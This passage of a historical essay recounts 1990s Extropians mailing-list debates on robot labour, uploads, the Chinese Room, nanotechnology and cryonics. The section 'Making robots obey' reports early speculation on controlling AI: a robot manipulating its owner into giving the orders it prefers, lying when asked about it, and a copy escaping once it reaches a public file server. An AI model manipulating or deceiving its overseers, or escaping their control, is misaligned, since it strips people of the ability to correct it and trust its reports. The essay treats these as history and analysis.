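The two men also disagreed about war. Moravec's chapter suggested that superintelligent beings would usually foresee how a conflict would end and settle it by compromise, surrender or merger. Hanson doubted that stupidity caused war, and added that people were already richer than the ancients could have imagined and still fought. Moravec answered that modern life keeps people under as much stress as a famine would. He said he had meant only that intelligence *sometimes* prevents war, as it had in the nuclear standoff. That example is weak for his purposes, because each side held back for fear that the other would destroy it, and a slow Ex can't threaten a fast one with destruction.

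Hanson was more optimistic about jobs. Moravec had worried that robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford, and Hanson pointed out that the robots' owners could buy them. Moravec had said much the same a paragraph later. More interestingly, Hanson suggested that workers should diversify. Most people's main asset is their future labour, which robots could make nearly worthless. If they also owned a share of the robots, the rising value of that share would offset the loss.

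Moravec replied that many people lack the skill or the inclination to invest, and that even clever investors have bad luck. Diversification helps protect against bad luck, but it does little for anyone who has nothing to invest before wages fall. A proposal by the automation expert James Albus, mentioned in Moravec's chapter, would cover them by giving every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. This is close to Hanson's advice, except that somebody would have to provide the shares.

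Hanson also posted a small model of why rich people work. Better tools make each hour of work more productive, so even wealthy people may want to keep working. Slaves or robots do the work *instead* of you. The following version isn't necessarily Hanson's own formula, but it behaves as he described. Suppose you have T hours to divide between work and leisure, you work L of them, and your robots do the equivalent of S hours of human work. Your tools multiply the output of all this labour by K. If your wellbeing is your leisure multiplied by your goods, it equals:

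(T − L) × K × (L + S)

This is highest when L = (T − S)/2. K has dropped out, so better tools don't change your working hours, but robots reduce them. With 100 hours available, you would work 50 without robots, 30 if they did 40 hours' worth of work, and none if they did 100. One member objected that Hanson was comparing hours with something that wasn't measured in hours. Counting the robots' work in hours of human labour avoids this problem.

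### Making robots obey

Moravec had few qualms about enslaving intelligent machines, because their makers could build them to enjoy it. Other members asked whether that would work.

Steve Witham considered the simplest method, a button that lets the owner reward the robot. He argued that the owner, the button and the robot then form one system, and if the robot supplies most of the intelligence, the owner becomes a minor part of it. Moravec answered that he meant the reward to come from a program inside the robot. The robot would feel good when its "psychology module" judged that its owner was happy. Witham then asked how anyone would teach the module what the owner really wanted.

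In the second *Extropians Digest* of 27 July, Peter McCluskey wrote that a module like Moravec's was easy enough to imagine if people designed each part of the first AIs by hand. But he expected people either to upload human minds, which would refuse to be slaves, or to use connectionism, which means training networks of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. He argued that the rewards that produce intelligence in a trained network encourage independent thought throughout the system and work against servility. He thought adding a conditioning system to such a network would be much harder, and he couldn't think how anyone would check that it worked. His greatest worry was that AI would harm humanity, through hostility or the sort of indifference people show to ants, before he and his friends could upload themselves.

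McCluskey's post holds up well. Today's leading AI systems are trained networks, and checking what goals they have learned is still an unsolved problem.

Edgar Swank agreed that making the owner happy was a dangerous goal. In the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August, he proposed that robots should follow orders instead, because an owner who gave a foolish order might have time to cancel it. He recognized that a clever robot could manipulate its owner into giving the orders it preferred, and his remedy was to ask it regularly whether it had done so. That only works if the robot answers honestly, which is in doubt. Swank accepted this for uploads, which would have their own interests and no compulsion to tell the truth. For other robots, he suggested using trained networks only for skills like vision and balance, with an ordinary logical program in charge and the networks able to communicate only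 through it.

Witham also expected events to move too fast for any of this to matter for long. He thought that by the time someone wrote the software for a human-level AI, plenty of computers would already be able to run it. He wrote in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July that "it's all over" once a copy reached a public file server.

### Where the arguments went next

Moravec's chapter appeared again in April 1994, in Max More's edited proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference. The argument about jobs returned in an April 1998 thread, when one member asked whether any occupation would be safe from automation over the next 20 to 30 years, and another replied that demand for labour was growing at least as fast as automation.

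Later that year Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's essay. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge responded, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Vinge reduced his position to two claims, which Hanson (1998) quoted in his reply in *Singularity*. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked plausible within a few more years of technical progress. The second was that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any before. These claims are much milder than saying that the human era will end. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean the future would be unknowable, and thought they still disagreed mainly about timing. Hal Finney suggested in another post from the debate that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because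 laboratories could produce ideas much faster than society could absorb them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI, was on the list by November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that list members had talked about contacting someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* but none had, so he was writing himself. In July 1999 another member asked for positive plans for AI that didn't rely on Asimov's laws, and Yudkowsky pointed him to his own document, "Coding a Transhuman AI". A few days later, members were again arguing about whether built-in control could work on a machine more intelligent than its makers. More, Yudkowsky and others were still debating in January 2026.

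Some of the people who developed the later field of AI safety were certainly on the list, but it's harder to show that they got their ideas there. Yudkowsky joined after the exchanges of July 1993, which weren't public, and the main ideas were available elsewhere. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces the fear of machines taking control to Alan Turing in 1951, and the idea of machines designing ever better machines to the statistician I. J. Good in 1959. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues 2010) cites Good and Vinge when it introduces the idea of an intelligence explosion.

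## Uploading, nanotechnology and cryonics

In July 1993, Robin Hanson listed overpopulation by copied minds and competition with them for wages among the future's likely problems. Eight months later he analyzed both in detail in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), arguing that if scientists learn to copy brains before they learn to build AI, copies will soon outnumber everyone else and wages will collapse. He thanked Finney, Moravec, Szabo and Vinge, among others, for comments on drafts, and said that many of the discussions behind the essay had taken place on the list.

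### Cheap copies and falling wages

Hanson began by assuming that AI is hard. After nine years of AI research, he suspected that computers would match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. He admitted that many AI researchers disagreed.

Copying a brain might be easier. Programmers can move software to a new kind of machine without understanding how the software works, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Similarly, scientists could model a brain's cells and connections without knowing how these produce thought. Small errors in the model could be tolerable, because real brains keep working despite small disturbances. But Hanson expected that models with important errors, such as in the effect of hormones on emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

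Once a mind is a program, it is easy to copy. A copy of a lawyer does not have to grow up or attend law school, so the number of lawyers can grow as fast as factories can build computers, as long as someone will pay for them.

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, who will have to start without her possessions, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She keeps agreeing to new copies until wages fall to the lowest level she thinks a copy could live on. Most uploads might refuse, but wages will still fall this far if a small minority accept and are too numerous to agree among themselves to keep wages up.

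Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and that clients always spend $100 million a year on lawyers. An upload called Ann needs $10,000 a year for computing, power and a bearable life, plus $2,000 a year to pay off the loan for her hardware. Her copies enter the profession until there are about 8,300 lawyers earning $12,000 each, and any human who can't live on that has to leave. Then another upload, Bob, is found to be just as good and willing to work for $9,000. The wage falls to $9,000, and about 11,100 copies of Bob replace the copies of Ann.

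Bob's arrival would change what people are like. After a few rounds, most minds would descend from the handful of people most willing to work hard for very little. Hanson thought that selection would then favour whatever brought a family of copies the best long-term return. Copies would give up luxuries that didn't make them more productive, though they wouldn't become as poor as possible. They would also worry less about death, and a copy that ran out of money and lost its hardware might see this as no worse than getting too drunk to remember a party.

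Hanson still thought that almost everyone could end up better off, because total wealth would rise and people who owned property, shares or loans to uploads could get richer without working. That outcome depends heavily on who owns what. In the example, clients get over eight times as many lawyers for their money once the Anns take over, but lenders receive only $2,000 of each $12,000 wage. If all the loan payments went to the 1,000 displaced lawyers, each would get about $17,000 a year and would need a lot of other investments to make up the rest of the $100,000 they used to earn.

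Hanson wanted to let people sell part of their future wages for shares in investment funds, to make the diversification he had recommended in 1993 easier. If voters demanded more, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he noted that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person. He also opposed delaying uploading, because computers would keep improving in the meantime, and the first few dozen people to upload could then copy themselves even more cheaply and fill even more of the jobs.

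Robin Hanson also worked out some of the physical details of uploads. An upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could move and think about 260 times faster than a human. It would use about 16 watts and glow in the air like Tinkerbell. Billions could live in one high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists another article he wrote about these tiny people in 1995.

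### Enslaving your own copies

The science fiction writer Edward O'Connell had already described a nastier way of arriving at much the same wages. In the Extropy Institute's digest of 17 July 1993, he imagined someone who is good at programming but doesn't enjoy it. This person fills a dungeon with copies of himself and puts them to work. He controls them through their pain and pleasure centres, so they may even enjoy it. The copies work for the price of their electricity, and O'Connell asked how anyone with a body to feed could compete.

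He pointed out that this ought to be allowed if your mind is your property. Extropians objected to coercion, but they also disliked people who try to save others from themselves, and here a man was coercing himself. O'Connell made an exception. He wanted a culture that refused to treat minds as property, and bounty hunters who would free the copies and get them a share of the profits. If there were too many to free, perhaps they could merge into one person with the memories of a thousand lives.

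Hanson's essay suggests a simpler answer to the puzzle about property. Two copies are identical only at the moment of copying. After that their lives diverge, and if one man keeps the money while the other is in chains, that is ordinary slavery. The owner could reply that he agreed to the arrangement beforehand, when he didn't know which of the two he would wake up as. But the enslaved copy can change his mind, and the chains stop him from acting on it.

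Freeing the slaves wouldn't solve O'Connell's economic problem, though. Hanson's lawyer and all her copies are free, and human lawyers still can't compete with them.

Peter McCluskey had argued that uploads would refuse to be slaves. Edgar Swank replied in the *Extropians Digest* of 1 August that this wasn't so obvious. He imagined a company that uploads a poor, dying man and gives him a life of virtual luxury in return for a few minutes a day directing a servile robot. If the man refuses, the company deletes him and finds someone else. Hanson worried more about theft, since a single stolen copy could become millions of hidden slaves. He thought uploads might want physical skulls that would destroy themselves if anyone broke in.

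### The Chinese Room

All this suffering matters only if uploads can feel anything. List members argued about that for at least two weeks in the summer of 1993, mostly through a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, as a computer follows a program. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand the messages or his replies. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough to produce understanding.

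Tim Starr, who edited a libertarian newsletter, defended Searle against nearly everyone else. Perry Metzger objected in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system. He added that a single neuron doesn't experience anything either, and nobody concludes from this that people aren't conscious. Ray Cromwell argued that chemistry follows from physics and biology from chemistry, so a neuron is a machine and a computer can simulate it. Starr answered that a mind might be natural without being mechanical. Dave Krieger accused Starr of quoting dishonestly and left the discussion, and Starr apologised.

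Hal Finney then described a different case to Starr, which he credited to "Richard Hoagland", probably meaning the philosopher John Haugeland. In it, a Chinese woman's brain has lost the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. A tiny, very fast "demon" runs from neuron to neuron and stimulates each one exactly as the chemicals would have done, so she walks and talks normally. Finney asked whether she was conscious. He remembered Searle saying yes, which surprised him because the demon seemed to do the same job as the man in the room.

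Starr also said yes, and added that it made no difference whether the demon itself was conscious. He wrote that we know brains somehow cause consciousness, but since we don't know how, we don't know whether anything else could.

That answer is consistent, because the woman still has her neurons and the room has none. But it makes consciousness depend entirely on neurons without explaining what is special about them. If a demon can replace the chemicals, perhaps another device could replace one neuron, then the next, until none were left. The result would be close to an upload, and Starr would need to say when the woman stopped being conscious.

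Anton Sherwood took a more practical view. He couldn't tell the Chinese Room from a person by its messages, so he would treat both as conscious. In the *Extropians Digest* of 9 August he asked why anyone should care about zombies, people who behave normally but feel nothing, if no one can detect them. Someone about to be uploaded has good reason to care, especially if the process destroys the original brain, but an employer doesn't. Hanson's forecast about wages requires only that uploads behave like people, so it could come true even if Searle was right.

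### Machines in the bloodstream

List members also discussed the safety of Drexler's machines. In July 1993 Elias Israel, who worked at Sun Microsystems, thought the idea of medical machines the size of a red blood cell, each with a powerful computer inside, should worry any software engineer. He doubted that people would ever write code good enough to trust with machines that could do so much damage.

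Nick Szabo asked what damage the machines could do. He argued that any single machine would be weak, that most errors would be harmless, and that cells are good at surviving chemical attack. He said doctors could test the machines in other mammals first, and designers could add safeguards against the worst failures, such as a machine injecting poison into a cell or making a virus. He pointed out that gene therapy already spread viruses through human tissue with no such safeguards.

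Szabo's reply works well for faults that affect one machine at a time, but software faults usually don't. A billion machines running the same program would share any bug, which could affect them all at once. Animal tests would catch many such bugs, but not one that depends on something found only in people.

Hans Moravec doubted that the machines would swim freely. He preferred a robot shaped like a bush, whose arms branch into smaller and smaller fingers until it has perhaps a trillion of them, each about a thousandth of a millimetre long. Engineers could approach the molecular scale gradually this way, and the robot would still be useful if they never reached it.

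By August, Szabo had heard two calls from mainstream environmentalists to halt or tightly regulate nanotechnology because of grey goo. He thought they were worrying about the possible misuse of a technology far more advanced than any that existed. He expected Drexler's version to take many decades, and complained that people who promised it soon made it easier to campaign against.

Drexler feared a sudden transition. In "Nanarchy", an email debate that *Extropy* printed in 1994, Hanson doubted that the transition would be so sudden. He was more afraid of one proposed remedy, automated police and defence, which he described as "creating nano-robots to rule us all".

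Drexler and James Donald disagreed about whether the machines would work, specifically about molecular bearings, the parts that would let one piece of a tiny machine turn inside another. Donald complained that Drexler had misrepresented his claims and called him an ignorant bluffer. Metzger replied that Drexler was "100% on target" and that Donald didn't seem to understand the field. Metzger's message quotes Donald's complaint but not his technical argument, so we can't tell from it who was right.

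People often objected that such bearings would stick. Shrinking a machine a thousandfold in every direction gives it a thousand times more surface area relative to its volume, so forces between surfaces matter much more. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Richard Feynman saw the problem in 1959 and suggested running small bearings dry, and Drexler analysed it in 1987. It is unclear whether Donald had this objection in mind.

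Later evidence favours Drexler on friction. The Foresight Institute reported that John Cumings and Alex Zettl had made a low-friction sliding bearing from nested carbon tubes, which they described in *Science* in 2000. But the bearing was just tubes sliding inside one another. Drexler's machines would need thousands of different parts with nearly every atom in the right place, and nobody has found a practical way to build them.

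### Cryonics

Drexler had linked cell repair machines to cryonics six years before the list began, in *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), a talk at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe. Szabo also called research on advanced nanotechnology critical for cryonics, though he expected to wait decades for the results.

The list had close ties to Alcor, the company More had joined. The June 1993 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics* contained an article by Krieger on revival and listed Keith Henson as a member of Alcor's board. Hanson later thanked both men for discussions that helped with his essay on uploads. From January 1994, Alcor charged new members $50,000 to preserve only the head, up from $41,000.

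Tony Hamilton, who worked at Intel, worried that Alcor had a near monopoly. Swank told him about three other organisations, including the American Cryonics Society, which Swank had helped to found. He wrote that the Cryonics Institute in Michigan would freeze a whole body for less than Alcor charged for a head. The institute used the sort of equipment found in a mortuary, which Swank thought might be safer than advanced equipment in untrained hands. He claimed that Alcor had accidentally pumped bleach into its latest patient. Swank had an obvious interest in making a rival look bad, though he was open about his connection to the American Cryonics Society.

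In lighter discussion, one member worried about how much email Alcor's patients would have to read when they woke up. Sherwood wondered what anyone would write to them apart from legal notices.

Hanson suggested that frozen patients might be among the first people to be uploaded, if the law made it easier to get permission to dissect their brains. He advised patients who wanted this to give permission in advance. Repairing a frozen brain would leave the patient with the same brain, whereas uploading would produce one or more programs that remembered being the patient.

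Members knew that uploading raised a problem about identity. Hanson's 1993 list of worries included loss of the "soul" through uploading, and the Extropy Institute's magazine carried an interview that year about a "credit theory of identity". In his essay, Hanson asked which copies should be punished if one of them committed a crime. He thought one workable rule was to hold them all responsible, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost.

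He expected that people who saw losing a copy as only forgetting would multiply faster than people who saw it as death. That seems likely if copying takes few resources. But it would make the first view more common without making it true, so it gives a cryonics patient no reason to believe that an upload would be the same person as the patient.

### The forecasts of 1995

In 1995 Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians published estimates of when various advances would arrive, including indefinite biological lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. According to a later summary, Drexler expected that by 2026 there would be complete molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

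As of December 2026, none of these has happened. Molecular technology has improved a great deal, but mostly not in the direction Drexler described. The economic forecast is so extreme that the summary may have garbled it, since even light takes over four years to reach the nearest star. Drexler came last of the seven in a later comparison of their forecasts. Szabo's 1993 guess that Drexler's nanotechnology was many decades away has held up much better.

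Hanson's essay gave no dates, but he expected uploads to come before AI. That now looks wrong, since AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has uploaded a human brain. Some of his reasoning still applies to AI. He expected janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers' because the first uploads would lack good bodies, and he gave the same advice about diversifying in case AI came first.

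In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes gave a talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", that offered an unflattering explanation for optimistic dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), recalled that Maes had collected people's public predictions of when minds would move into computers and plotted them against the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. He said the two years matched for each forecaster. Drexler, who turned seventy in 2025, had said in his 1985 talk that he started from the engineering and not from a wish to live forever.
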